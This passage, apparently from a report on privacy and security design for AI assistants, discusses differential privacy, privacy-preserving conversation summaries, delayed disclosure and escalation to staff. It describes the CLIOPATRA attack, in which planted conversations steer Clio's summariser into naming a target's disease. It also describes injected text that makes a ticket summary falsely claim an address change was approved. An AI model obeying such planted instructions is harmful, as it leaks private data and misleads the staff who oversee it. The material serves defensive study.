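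If the company sets a total limit of ε = 1 and wants to answer 100 questions, each answer can use only 0.01. The average error with 500 customers then rises from $1.20 to $120, the same as for one question about five customers. If the company accepts a small δ, more careful accounting can make the total grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions. Once the total reaches the limit, the assistant still has to stop answering new questions about those records.

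Lahjouji and Colaco describe two ways to manage such a limit. The company can fix the privacy loss it allows and accept the resulting accuracy, or fix the accuracy it needs and minimize the privacy loss. They also count leaks from combining answers and from inference across sessions among the risks that assistants working with data are least protected against.

The freight company could more simply calculate a table of noisy averages once a month and give the assistant only the table. Under differential privacy, using a released answer causes no further privacy loss, provided nobody goes back to the records. Customers could then ask a thousand questions, or get the assistant to recite the whole table, without learning more about any contract than the table already reveals. The assistant couldn't answer questions about groups that aren't in the table, and each month's table would add to the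 total privacy loss for customers whose rates stay the same.

### Summaries written by a model

A written summary normally has no ε, so when a model summarises the month's complaints, nothing limits how much one complaint can change the text. The refund assistant in the Singapore and Korea tests wrote a fluent summary that included the customer's confidential risk level.

The best-documented attempt to make such summaries safe is *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a system that Anthropic uses to study what people do with its Claude models and now calls Anthropic Insights. A small model first notes what each conversation is about, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar notes and drops any group below a minimum size. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group. Another model grades the descriptions for privacy, and analysts see only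 those that pass.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports a trial with outside researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any of them. This made the studies less useful, because a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch when nobody could look at the conversations. The teams tested their questions on a public collection of chats first, but some questions that worked there failed on the real data.

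### An attack on Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built their own copy of Clio and tested what its summaries could leak. Their attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease that person has mentioned to an assistant.

If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 fake conversations that mention the same age, gender and symptom as the real one and instruct the summarising model to name the disease. If Clio puts the real conversation in the same group, the group reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description of it. Otherwise the group has only 49 members and Clio drops it. A minimum group size therefore gives little protection when one person can write most of the group. This resembles the subtraction attack, because the attacker supplies every record in the group except one.

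The researchers mixed 100 invented medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real chats. The most cautious version of the attack guesses only when a summary names a disease. When Clio ran on Qwen models, this version produced an answer for 65% of the targets, and nearly all the answers were right. When Clio ran on Claude models, it produced an answer for 17%, and all were right. With 100,000 chats, the attack found the right group less often. Even when the attacker knew five symptoms, it succeeded against only 2% of targets with the Claude models, but it still made no wrong guesses.

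In a separate test, Clio's privacy grader approved all 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top grade. Its rationale was that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information. A stronger grading model also flagged none of them.

Anthropic's own audit reached a more favourable result. Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the summaries from its trial, along with two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, and the team couldn't identify any users. But the team worked from existing summaries, so the audit didn't test planted conversations. Anthropic considers planting them possible but impractical, because an attacker wouldn't know which weeks a study covered and the fakes would have to be picked in a random sample from a huge number of conversations. Groups must also contain a minimum number of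 different users, and staff read every description before release. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for a service with its volume of traffic, and the fall to 2% supports it. The freight company is much more vulnerable. If it gets 1,000 complaints a month, it is close to the conditions in which the attack worked best, and a customer could easily send 49 of them.

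### Building a guarantee into summaries

Google's Urania, which *SHIP* (2026) describes as a differentially private version of Clio, addresses this by limiting what the summarising model receives. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues explain, software first groups the conversations by finding cluster centres with a differentially private method and assigning each conversation to the nearest one. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops the groups whose noisy size is too small. For each conversation in a sample, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. The model that writes the summary receives only these keywords.

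The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from finding the centres, measuring the groups and counting the keywords. Writing the summary adds no further loss, since the writer never goes back to the conversations. The guarantee holds even if the models misbehave. A hostile conversation that tricks the model that picks keywords can still raise the counts of at most five words on the list, each by one.

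Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible diseases, which is close to the worst possible choice. Depending on the model, between 15% and 51% of the attack's confident answers were right at ε = 25, and between 58% and 100% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Both settings are so loose that the formal guarantee is nearly worthless, so the noise helped more than the guarantee ensures. Stronger privacy settings make the summaries less useful, and Annamalai and colleagues report that even at weak settings, Urania's summaries miss topics that ordinary ones include.

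A very large dataset makes strong privacy settings practical. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Google's Gemini to create or edit images. They reported on about 800 groups with a total privacy loss of at most 0.04, and nobody looked at an image or read an individual prompt. With that limit, someone who was 50% sure that a particular conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure after seeing the results. The limit applies to a single conversation, so for a person with 30 conversations in the data it would be 1.2.

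The freight company could give its sales managers' assistant similar summaries of complaints, but it has far fewer records, so each one is harder to hide. On a route with 20 customers, an average rate released at ε = 0.04 would be off by $750 on average, which is more than the difference between the cheapest and most expensive contracts.

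## Delayed disclosure: information that becomes safe with age

Averages don't help someone who is asking about a single truck. Because truck positions go out of date within hours, the freight company can use delayed disclosure instead. This means releasing information only after a set time, when it has lost some or all of its sensitivity.

The company can delay either what the assistant receives or what it sends. It could copy truck positions into the assistant's database once they are a day old, so that the assistant answers immediately from old data. Or the company could work out an answer from the live position and hold it back for a day. Either way, the customer gets day-old facts. *Age-Dependent Differential Privacy* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) counts both methods as ageing.

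Giving an assistant old data is safer than giving it live data and delaying its answers. A delayed answer could be stolen before its release, and if the assistant wrote it, the live position was in its context, where a thief could trick the assistant into revealing it before the day was over. Few customers would wait a day for a chat reply anyway. Delaying finished work makes more sense for scheduled publications, such as a monthly report that staff prepare with software no outsider can influence.

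### Secrets that fade and secrets that last

A record of a truck's position becomes less sensitive as the truck moves. A sealed bid loses most of its value to rivals once the customer has awarded the contract, although they can still learn something about the bidder's costs from it before the next tender. A company's profits stop being secret when it announces them. Their release should wait for the announcement, since a fixed delay would reveal the figure early if the announcement slipped by a week.

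A home address loses little of its sensitivity with age. A driver's address from three years ago may well still be correct, so delaying its disclosure by a month would not protect him. Zhang and colleagues give genomes as an example of data that doesn't change with time, and leave their protection to ordinary differential privacy.

Biologists have had to sort their records in a similar way, because collectors and poachers use them to find rare species. Chapman (2020), in *Current Best Practices for Generalizing Sensitive Species Occurrence Data*, reports that plant collections seem more inclined to restrict their data than mammal or insect collections, perhaps because a plant will still be where it was recorded. The exceptions among animals include bat roosts and falcon nests. An animal's location therefore stays sensitive if the animal remains there or keeps coming back.

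Chapman recommends that every sensitive record carry a reason for the restriction and a date for reviewing it. The freight company, for example, could review its contract rates when each contract expires. A review needn't end in release, and it can also identify information that has become more sensitive, such as the location of a depot that has started storing medicines.

### Putting the delay in the data store

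If the company gave its assistant live positions and told it not to reveal any less than a day old, the assistant would hold the secret. The delay would then depend on the assistant following that instruction and having the correct time, and a thief could try to mislead it by claiming that it is already the next day.

A better design uses a separate database. Software copies each truck position into it after 24 hours, measured by the software's own clock, and the assistant's tools can read only that database. Neither the customer nor the model can change the cutoff. If two freight companies' trucks took the same routes until noon yesterday and different routes since, their assistants would give the same replies at noon today. The original records stay unchanged for the dispatchers. Chapman also advises restricting the distributed copy of species records and never altering the stored original.

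This only works if the dates are right. *Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (2026) examined a collection of 5,931 passages used to test whether software can find facts from the right period. Of these, 11.2% had the date 1 January 1970, a common placeholder for a missing date, and another 11.1% had the birth year of the person they described. A filter that released everything more than a day old would release all of these misdated passages, however new their contents were. The freight company should date each position by when its own software received it, and treat a record without a valid date as new.

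The filter also has to cover every other source of the same information. If the assistant can search the company's inbox, it can find an e-mail from this morning in which a driver says he has broken down outside Kearney and will be there all night. A live arrival estimate causes the same problem, because a thief who knows the destination and learns that the truck is two hours away can search the last 120 miles or so of road.

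There is little evidence on assistants with this kind of delay, and nobody appears to have published a test of one that uses it to protect secrets. Reviews of retrieval security describe other controls. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) discusses permissions based on a user's role and on individual document fields, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers permissions, differential privacy and encryption.

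The closest work was done for a different purpose, to test whether models can forecast. Researchers ask a model about past events as though they had not happened yet, so they have to keep later information from it. *TEMPO* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. The simplest is a prompt telling the model to reason only from information available before a cutoff date. Another filters the model's search results to exclude anything published after that date. The filter works outside the model, as the freight company's would, but it can't remove later information that the model learned in training.

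Training a model on company records is less risky for positions than for other secrets. By the time the freight company has fine-tuned a model on last year's dispatch records, the positions in them are months old, but the drivers' addresses would still be as sensitive as before.

### A definition that includes age

Ordinary differential privacy limits what an answer reveals about the records used to calculate it, even if those records are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues adapted the definition for an adversary who wants only current information.

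Let X₀ be the records at the time of the calculation, M(X₀) the answer, and Xₜ the records t days later, when the adversary reads it. The procedure M is (ε, t)-age-dependent differentially private if, for any x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible answers,

P(M(X₀) ∈ E | Xₜ = x) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X₀) ∈ E | Xₜ = x′).

This definition compares two versions of the present, whereas the ordinary one compares two versions of the records behind the answer. When t is zero, the two definitions are the same (with δ set to zero). When t is large, the old answer may be almost equally likely whatever the present looks like, in which case the adversary learns almost nothing about the present from it.

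How quickly that happens depends on how fast the records change. Zhang and colleagues measure this with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a truck shuttles between Omaha and Denver. If it is in Denver now, there is a 70% chance it was in Omaha yesterday, and if it is in Omaha now, the chance is 40%. The distance between these two distributions of yesterday's location is 0.3.

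Δ(t) is the largest such distance for any person and any two present states, looking back t days. If Δ(t) is 1, some pair of present states has completely different pasts. If it is 0, the present has no connection with the past. The main theorem states that a procedure with an ordinary guarantee of ε also has an age-dependent guarantee of

ε(t) = ln(1 + Δ(t) × (e^ε − 1)).

For any two present states, the probabilities of the past states overlap except for a share of at most Δ(t). Within the overlap, the answer doesn't help to tell the two present states apart. In the remaining share, the ordinary guarantee limits the ratio of probabilities to e^ε. The overall ratio is therefore at most (1 − Δ(t)) + Δ(t) × e^ε, which is the expression inside the logarithm. The delay adds no protection when Δ(t) = 1 and reduces the privacy loss to zero when Δ(t) = 0.

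The proof assumes that each person's record changes independently of the others, so it wouldn't cover trucks travelling in convoy. The guarantee holds even if an adversary knows exactly how likely each move is. As with ordinary differential privacy, processing the answer further doesn't weaken the guarantee.

For some kinds of random movement, a second theorem gives a similar guarantee without any noise. The freight company gives out exact positions, so it needs this theorem.

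### The travelling billionaire

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a billionaire who divides his time between two towns, A and B. Each day he has a 10% chance of moving to the other. An adversary initially thinks he is equally likely to be in either town, then sees the mean income of town A, published with noise at ε = 2. The billionaire's income is so large that this figure mostly shows whether he is there.

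If the adversary reads the figure immediately, he can guess the right town with a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, which is 38 percentage points better than a coin toss. If the figure is old, the billionaire may have moved since, which can make a right guess wrong or a wrong guess right. Each day therefore reduces the adversary's advantage by a fifth, and after t days his probability of guessing correctly is 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.8ᵗ.

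| Age of the figure | Chance of a correct guess, by the paper's formula | Chance printed in the paper | Limit guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 3 days | 69% | 65% | 81% |
| 6 days | 60% | 58% | 73% |
| 10 days | 54% | 53% | 63% |

The printed figures don't match the formula, probably because the calculation included one day too many. Apart from rounding, they match the formula's results after 4, 7 and 11 days. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because waiting six days still protects the billionaire about as well as publishing at once with ε = 0.4, which would need five times as much noise.

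The theorem's limits are higher because it uses only Δ(t), which is 0.8ᵗ here, and must hold for every process with the same Δ(t). A company that knows how its trucks move can calculate the risk more accurately by doing so directly.

The difference is even larger when the releases continue. The privacy loss jumps with each new figure and falls again until the next one. In the billionaire's case, the formula for repeated releases gives a finite limit only if they are at least nine days apart, so it gives none for daily figures. But even if somebody published the billionaire's exact location every day, six days late, the adversary would guess his present town correctly only 63% of the time. The earlier reports would add nothing useful to the latest one, because his next move depends only on where he is.

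### What old data still reveals

Trucks have destinations, so two old positions reveal more than one. They show which way the truck was heading and how fast.

Routine is a bigger problem. If the billionaire changed towns every day without fail, Δ(t) would stay at 1 for ever, and an adversary could work out his present town from a report of any age by counting the days. A truck that takes phones from the same warehouse every Tuesday has much the same problem, because last Tuesday's route is a good forecast of next Tuesday's.

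Researchers who track elephants treat old positions as dangerous because a poacher can wait at a favourite waterhole without knowing where the elephant is today. Jacob, De Boer and colleagues, in *Environmental Determinants of Foraging Site Revisitation by African Elephants (Loxodonta africana)*, studied why elephants return to certain feeding sites, and withheld both the tracks and the sites for security reasons. Teixeira, van der Westhuizen and Shrader, in *Despite Potential Risks African Elephants Do Not Always Avoid Mountaineering*, restricted access to the elephants' positions because they would show poachers which places the animals prefer.

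The age-dependent definition also does not protect information about the past. Zhang and colleagues consider only adversaries who want the present state, and leave for later work those who want to know whether someone ever visited a certain place. A competitor could use month-old positions to find out which warehouses the freight company serves. Old positions can also reveal information that stays sensitive. If a driver takes his truck home at weekends, a few Saturdays' positions reveal his address. The company should remove these stops however old they are.

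Other work on privacy over time assumes that old data does become harmless. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024) covers running totals in which each record gets less protection as it ages. The faster the protection expires, the less error has to be added to the totals. This might suit a count of late deliveries, but not a count of visits to drivers' homes.

A release can also become more precise with time. *Gradual Release of Sensitive Data under Differential Privacy* (Koufogiannis, Han and Pappas, 2015) studies how to publish a noisy figure first and a more accurate one later, when the data needs less protection. The freight company might publish an average rate at ε = 0.1 while the contracts are in force, and a better figure after they expire. If it added fresh noise the second time, the privacy losses would add up. The paper's method links the noise in the two figures,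 so the total privacy loss can be ε = 1 and the second figure can be as accurate as if the company had published it alone at ε = 1.

### A moving load and a parked load

The right delay for a load that moves every day depends on the length of the trip. The drive from Omaha to Denver is about 540 miles and takes a day, so with a 24-hour delay the truck has normally unloaded before anyone can find out where it was. A one-day delay isn't enough for a load from Los Angeles to New York, which spends about five days on the road, because a thief who knows the destination can add a day's driving to yesterday's position and get a fair idea of where the truck is.

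A delay protects a load even less when the load stops. Suppose a truck full of phones parks at noon on Monday and leaves at noon the following Monday. With a 24-hour delay, the assistant starts giving out the truck's location at noon on Tuesday, and that location stays correct for the next six days. The delay would have to be at least as long as the stop, and the company often can't tell in advance how long that will be.

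The company could instead count the delay from when the truck leaves. Agencies in Arizona and New Mexico follow a similar rule for endangered Mexican wolves, according to *Wolf Location Sharing* (2025), Western Landowners Alliance's comparison of practices in several states. Ranchers who are losing livestock can ask for places where tracking collars recorded a cluster of positions, but only once the wolves have been gone for at least three days. The agencies leave out dens and pack gathering sites, and the freight company should likewise leave out drivers' homes.

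Delayed disclosure has a problem with trucks that it doesn't have with a list of clusters. If the assistant released each position a day after the truck left it, a thief following the truck would see a series of points along the highway and then nothing, and would conclude that it had stopped just beyond the last one. The gap would reveal the parked load, much as a refusal can.

The simplest remedy is to release nothing about a trip until a day after delivery, and then release the whole route. The delay is then long enough for both loads, whether the trip takes one day or twelve. The same rule must apply to every truck, so that refusals don't reveal which loads are valuable. A thief could still learn a regular route from past releases, so the company would have to vary the routes of valuable loads or never release them.

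### Delay rules for bonds and wolves

Financial regulators use delay to protect dealers. A dealer who has just bought a large block of bonds usually wants to sell it on, and if competitors can see how large the block is, they will offer less for it. The European Union normally requires prompt publication of trades, but from 4 May 2026 its markets regulator, ESMA, allowed firms to withhold only the volume of medium-sized trades in heavily traded government bonds until the end of the trading day (*On allowing supplementary deferrals for sovereign bonds under MiFIR*, 2026).

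ESMA's reason is that publication within 15 minutes could make dealers less willing to trade. This is plausible, but the decision doesn't quantify the benefit. ESMA will monitor how firms use the exception and report to the European Commission. ICMA (2025), a bond industry association, also argues that delays protect trading in larger amounts, though its members include the firms that would gain. The delay disadvantages everyone else who trades that day, because they don't know the volumes. A dealer who needs three days to resell the bonds gets only partial protection.

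Wildlife agencies have to protect animals from people who would use location data to kill them. *Troubling issues at the frontier of animal tracking for conservation and management* (Cooke, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017) collects cases of such misuse. In India, somebody tried unsuccessfully to break into the collar data of Bengal tigers. In Western Australia, people used tracking data to find and kill white sharks that researchers had tagged to protect them. Delaying publication would not have saved the sharks, because the agency that issued the research permits had direct access to the data. These cases show that tracking data can endanger animals, but not how common such misuse is or how much a delay reduces it.

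American states have different rules for publishing wolves' locations. Colorado Parks and Wildlife's *Wolves in Colorado* offers a monthly map of the watersheds where collared wolves have been. The map covering 27 October to 24 November 2026 was due on 25 November, so its newest positions could have been only a day old. The wolves' protection comes largely from the size of the watersheds and the lack of dates within the month. California's map is updated daily and shows each collared wolf's last known location as a hexagon of nearly four and a half square miles, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife hides known den sites at certain times of year, and may withdraw the map if people use it to harass wolves.

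Much of the harm from delayed wolf locations falls on ranchers. The Western Landowners Alliance reports that some ranchers moved their animals to safety after getting a location, while others unknowingly moved theirs close to an active den. Some thought agencies were deliberately withholding information when updates came late, and in a few areas relations became so bad that agency staff are no longer welcome on ranches. But it isn't clear that fresher information would prevent many attacks. Oregon sent ranchers automatic text alerts from 2013 to 2017, and these didn't seem to reduce conflict. Many wolves have no collar, and those that do can travel a long way between the time the collar records a position and the time it transmits it.

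Old data is most useful for questions about groups. Zhang and colleagues simulated 20 people moving at random between two places and measured how far an old average was from the current one. The error grew as the data aged and then levelled off, because the average changes much less than any one person's location. When noise was the only protection, the error grew without limit as the privacy loss approached zero. They found a similar pattern in electricity readings from 40 London households, but the privacy guarantee only started to improve once the readings were 18 hours old, partly because they used a rough upper bound for Δ(t).

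The freight assistant could therefore use last month's trips to tell a customer how long the drive to Denver usually takes, with little loss of accuracy. It would be little help to a customer whose refrigerated truck is six hours late and who is deciding whether to send the warehouse staff home. The assistant should at least give the date of its information, since a truck that was in Lincoln yesterday may have left since. The California map does this by showing when each collar last transmitted.

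Someone with current information still has to deal with the late truck. Colorado has a similar arrangement for ranchers who need more than the monthly map. According to The Colorado Sun, they can ask agency staff, who check the collar data and tell them whether any known wolves are in the area, without giving the exact location.

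## Handing sensitive requests to trained staff

The customer with the late refrigerated truck needs a dispatcher at the freight company, who can see where the truck is and decide how much to tell him. The assistant escalates his question, which means handing it to a person who has information or authority that the assistant lacks. The company also escalates every request to change a delivery address.

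Many assistants already involve people in a different way, called approval. The assistant prepares an action, such as sending an e-mail, and a person accepts or rejects it. For example, GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read files on its own but must ask the user before making other tool calls (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

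An assistant that waits for approval already has the tool and usually the data. If a thief talks it into preparing an address change and a busy employee approves it, the load goes to the thief. With escalation, the assistant has no tool for changing addresses, so the thief has to persuade a person who considers the request from the beginning. Approval also comes too late to keep most secrets out of the context. The assistant must read the truck's position before it can draft a message saying that the truck is near Kearney, unless the software gives it a handle in place of the position.

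It also matters who approves. Copilot asks its own user, which makes sense because it acts on the user's behalf. In the freight company's chat, the user may be the thief, so only an employee's approval would be a useful safeguard.

Even an employee's approval shouldn't give the assistant new permissions. In Zhang's Agent libOS, approval is one of several conditions an action must meet, and it can't replace a permission the assistant lacks. Under this rule, an employee who clicks yes by mistake could release one message but couldn't give the customer assistant access to the dispatchers' map.

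### A handoff from start to finish

Suppose someone using a customer's login writes in the chat that the loading dock has flooded and asks for Thursday's delivery of phones to go to a different warehouse.

The simplest way to start a handoff is with a fixed rule, under which the assistant's only tool for address changes opens a ticket for staff. The rule has to cover every load, because handing off only the valuable ones would reveal which they were. The company could also let the model judge which requests are sensitive. This might catch cases that nobody listed, such as a customer who seems to be writing under threat, but a customer can try to argue the model out of a handoff.

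The assistant can't change an address, so a thief who talks it out of a handoff still doesn't get the address changed. Mistakes about when to escalate therefore waste time and annoy customers, but they don't release secrets. The company can let the model hand off more requests than the rule requires, as long as it can't cancel any handoffs.

An employee then has to find out who is asking. The software attaches the customer's login to the ticket, but a thief may have stolen the password, so the employee calls the number in the company's records and ignores any number given in the chat. The ticket should show when the number on record last changed, since a thief with the password might have recently replaced it.

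The ticket shows the employee the load, the current and requested addresses, and the customer's original message. It leaves out the customer's contract rate and the driver's home address because the employee doesn't need them. If the customer confirms the request on the phone, the employee makes the change with a tool that the assistant can't call.

The answer has to reach the customer without passing through the assistant's context. The employee can give it by phone or put it in a part of the customer's account that the assistant can't read. The assistant receives only a fixed status, such as "closed", and can tell the customer that staff have dealt with the request.

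The handoff is easy to get wrong if an employee joins the chat and later returns it to the assistant, because everything the employee typed would then be in the assistant's context. The software has to remove those messages first. The company must also keep staff notes on the ticket out of the assistant's searches, or another customer might later get the assistant to reveal them.

In the case of the late truck, the dispatcher calls the warehouse manager at the number on record to say the truck has broken down near Kearney and will arrive at nine. The manager may well type this into the chat when he asks about rebooking. The truck's location is then in the assistant's context, but only in a conversation with someone who already knows it. If the company stores each customer's notes separately, the location won't carry over into other customers' conversations.

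### A false story in a good summary

An employee with dozens of tickets to clear would rather read a two-line summary than a long chat, and language models write fluent ones. An attacker can also reach staff through the summary.

Suppose the thief writes that the night shift has already confirmed his identity and only needs somebody to enter the new address. The assistant might summarise this as "Verified customer needs Thursday's load redirected. Night shift has approved." The summary leaves out the fact that all of this came from the customer. The employee would have been suspicious of the original message, but now reads the same claim in the company's own ticket, worded like a colleague's note.

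An outsider who never joins the chat could do the same by writing in the delivery-notes field that summaries of this load should say dispatch approved the new address. A summary can also be wrong without any attacker, as the refund assistant's closing report was in the Singapore and Korea tests.

The company can limit the damage by having ordinary software fill in everything on the ticket that is relevant to the customer's identity: the login, the result of the call-back and the date of the last change to the contact details. Any summary on the ticket should be labelled as written by a model and shown beside the customer's own message. Staff should disregard a claim that the night shift approved something unless the night shift recorded the approval.

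Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may manipulate the information in an approval request. They suggest showing where each piece of data came from and its security label, because an attacker can't alter the labels, but they leave the design of such a screen to later work. In Zhang's system, the software produces a preview of the action in a standard form, so an employee can compare the actual recipient and message with the assistant's description of them.

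### Staff who give secrets away

Handing requests to staff makes sense only if staff are harder to trick than the assistant, or if tricking them does less harm. Two recent cases are evidence against the first condition.

In July 2025, the cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its computer help desk, over a cyberattack in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* sets out the allegations. A hacker called the help desk, posed as a Clorox employee and asked for new passwords. Over three calls in one day, the help desk reset the passwords and the employee's second login check, and changed the phone number that received the login codes. The hacker then did the same with the account of someone in IT security.

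The hackers needed no great skill, if the transcripts in the lawsuit are accurate. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply By Asking* (2025) quotes one exchange in which the caller says he can't connect because he has no password, and the agent answers, "So let me provide the password to you OK?" Clorox wants $380 million plus punitive damages. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it only for a narrow range of help-desk services, which it reasonably performed, and that Clorox's own security was inept.

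Under Clorox's rules, help-desk workers were supposed to send callers to a verification tool called MyID or, if it wasn't working, ask for their username and their manager's name. After a reset, they had to e-mail both the employee and the manager. The lawsuit alleges that they did none of this. The reset tool worked whether or not anybody had checked the caller, so the help desk could fail to follow the rules, just as an AI assistant can fail to follow a sentence in its system prompt. A tool that stayed locked until MyID had confirmed the caller would have stopped the hacker at the first request. The backup questions were also weak, since a manager's name is often easy to find.

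Criminals paid a small group of overseas support agents at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customer data, according to a company statement that The Hacker News (2025) quotes. The data covered less than 1% of the customers who trade in a typical month. Weiss and Roberts (2025) put the number at tens of thousands of people. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick these customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay. Fortune (2025) reports that Coinbase expected the breach to cost between $180 million and $400 million.

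A criminal can't bribe a language model, but a message that works on one copy of an assistant may work on all of them. A criminal who bribes an employee risks being reported and has to start again with the next one.

### Anti-phishing training

Neither case shows how often staff turn such callers away, because failed attempts don't make the news. Researchers have measured something similar by sending employees fake phishing e-mails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link or entering a password.

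*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The employees received a fake phishing e-mail about once a month, and the trial used ten different e-mails in all. The hospital system randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link was shown training. This was either general or about that particular e-mail, and either a page to read or an interactive exercise. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error message.

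Training lowered the average failure rate by 2%. The employees also took a general security course every year, and those who had completed it recently did no better than the rest. Which e-mail they received mattered far more. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, whereas 30.8% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once.

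One reason is that few people got much training. In a typical round, only the 10% or so who clicked saw a training page. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of employees who reached the material completed it. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later e-mail, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who finished the pages without exercises did worse afterwards.

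Other results are mixed. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 company employees in which training had no benefit and may have done harm. A smaller follow-up found a slight improvement, but e-mails that only warned of consequences for failing worked just as well. Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated the negative result on a large scale in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a more encouraging 2017 experiment by Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher, in which mindfulness training made people less susceptible to phishing than either more rules or no training. This suggests that a habit of pausing may help more than a longer list of warning signs.

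Clicking a link is a smaller mistake than giving out an address, and most hospital employees don't spend their day deciding who may have which information. A small team whose only job is to decide this should do better. But nearly a third of recipients in the trial fell for one e-mail, while fewer than 3% of indirect attacks on GPT-6 Sol succeeded, so the trial gives no reason to think that an ordinary employee is harder to fool than the best current models. Employees also make many mistakes about honest requests, as students did in the experiment where they judged who should have confidential information.

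The San Diego researchers recommend spending the effort on technical measures, such as requiring a second proof of identity and using password managers that work only on the correct website. A password manager compares the website's address with the stored one, so a convincing e-mail does not affect the result.

### Checks and limits for staff

The better argument for escalation is that staff can check a request in ways the person making it doesn't control. If a thief has stolen a customer's password and fooled the assistant, an employee can still phone the real customer. The employee can also ask a dispatcher, who may know that another truck unloaded that morning at the supposedly flooded dock. Employees also risk losing their jobs and being prosecuted, although this didn't stop the Coinbase agents who took the money. Coinbase fired them and is pressing for criminal charges.

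Trying to trick staff also takes longer than trying to trick the assistant. A program can send the assistant a thousand messages overnight, but if the office got a thousand phone calls about diverted loads, the staff would notice and be discussing them by mid-morning.

Software can do some of these checks. It can send a code to the phone number in the customer's records and make an ordinary address change when the customer enters the code. Staff then handle the exceptions, such as a contact who has left the customer's firm or lost the phone. A thief who can't pass the ordinary check will claim to be one of these exceptions, as the caller at Clorox did when he said that his second login check wasn't working. The company should therefore be strictest with the exceptions, even though this makes things harder for honest customers who already have a problem. For example, it could call a second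 contact at the customer's firm and hold the load until someone there confirms the change.

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service employee whose employer caps the refunds they can give. It expects that outsiders will sometimes mislead or even threaten such an employee. OpenAI advises anyone connecting a model to other software to ask what controls a human in the same position should have, and to apply the same controls to the model.

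The limits that the freight company places on its assistant would also suit its staff. An employee needs only the records attached to a ticket, and has no reason to search for any driver by name. Redirecting a load could require two employees, so a thief would have to fool or bribe both. Bribery could still work, since an accomplice could open tickets about the loads he wanted, but each ticket would leave a record with the employee's name on it.

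Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach* shows how such limits can reduce the harm from a breach. The support agents could see customers' names, home addresses, balances and images of their identity documents. They couldn't see passwords or the private keys that control the currency, and saw only the last four digits of social security numbers. The thieves therefore couldn't take anyone's money directly and had to trick each customer into sending it. But the limits were too loose to stop a few agents from copying many people's records, and the company has since added stronger controls and monitoring.

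OpenAI concedes that it is not always feasible or worth the cost to use a model that resists social engineering better than people do. Even if the freight company could afford one, it would have a reason to keep drivers' addresses away from the model, because an assistant that talks to every customer is exposed to far more manipulation attempts than an employee who sees a few dozen tickets a day.

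### Approval by habit

Most actions an assistant submits for approval are harmless. If one in a thousand is an attack, the employee has to approve 999 harmless actions for every attack they need to catch. Kolluri and colleagues cite earlier research on confirmation fatigue, in which people start approving security prompts without considering them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call approval itself a safety risk when the people checking are tired or overloaded. Neither team tested this on people, but employees who close a training page within ten seconds probably don't read every approval prompt carefully.

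One remedy is to ask people less often. Software that labels data can allow an action automatically when the labels satisfy the policy, and refer only the rest to a person. Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, propose two measures of how much an agent depends on people. Let vᵢ be the number of actions in task i that the software can't clear automatically. The first measure, human-in-the-loop load, is the sum of vᵢ over all the tasks the agent completes. The second, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with vᵢ no greater than k, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without asking anyone.

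These measures correct an unfairness in earlier tests of systems such as CaMeL and FIDES. Those tests counted a task as failed if a policy blocked one of its steps, and compared the results with those of an ordinary assistant with no restrictions on its actions. In practice, an ordinary assistant would often need approval before each action with consequences.

The team also built Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES. Prudentia gives the planning model the policies that apply to its tools, so the model can look for a plan that won't need approval. The agent can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data instead of approving each action based on it. For example, if an e-mail contains a to-do list of ten items, the user can either endorse the e-mail once or approve ten separate actions.

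The table gives results on AgentDojo with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI.

| System | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without asking anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, asking before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| The same assistant, asking only when labels don't satisfy the policy | 32.4 | 35.5% |
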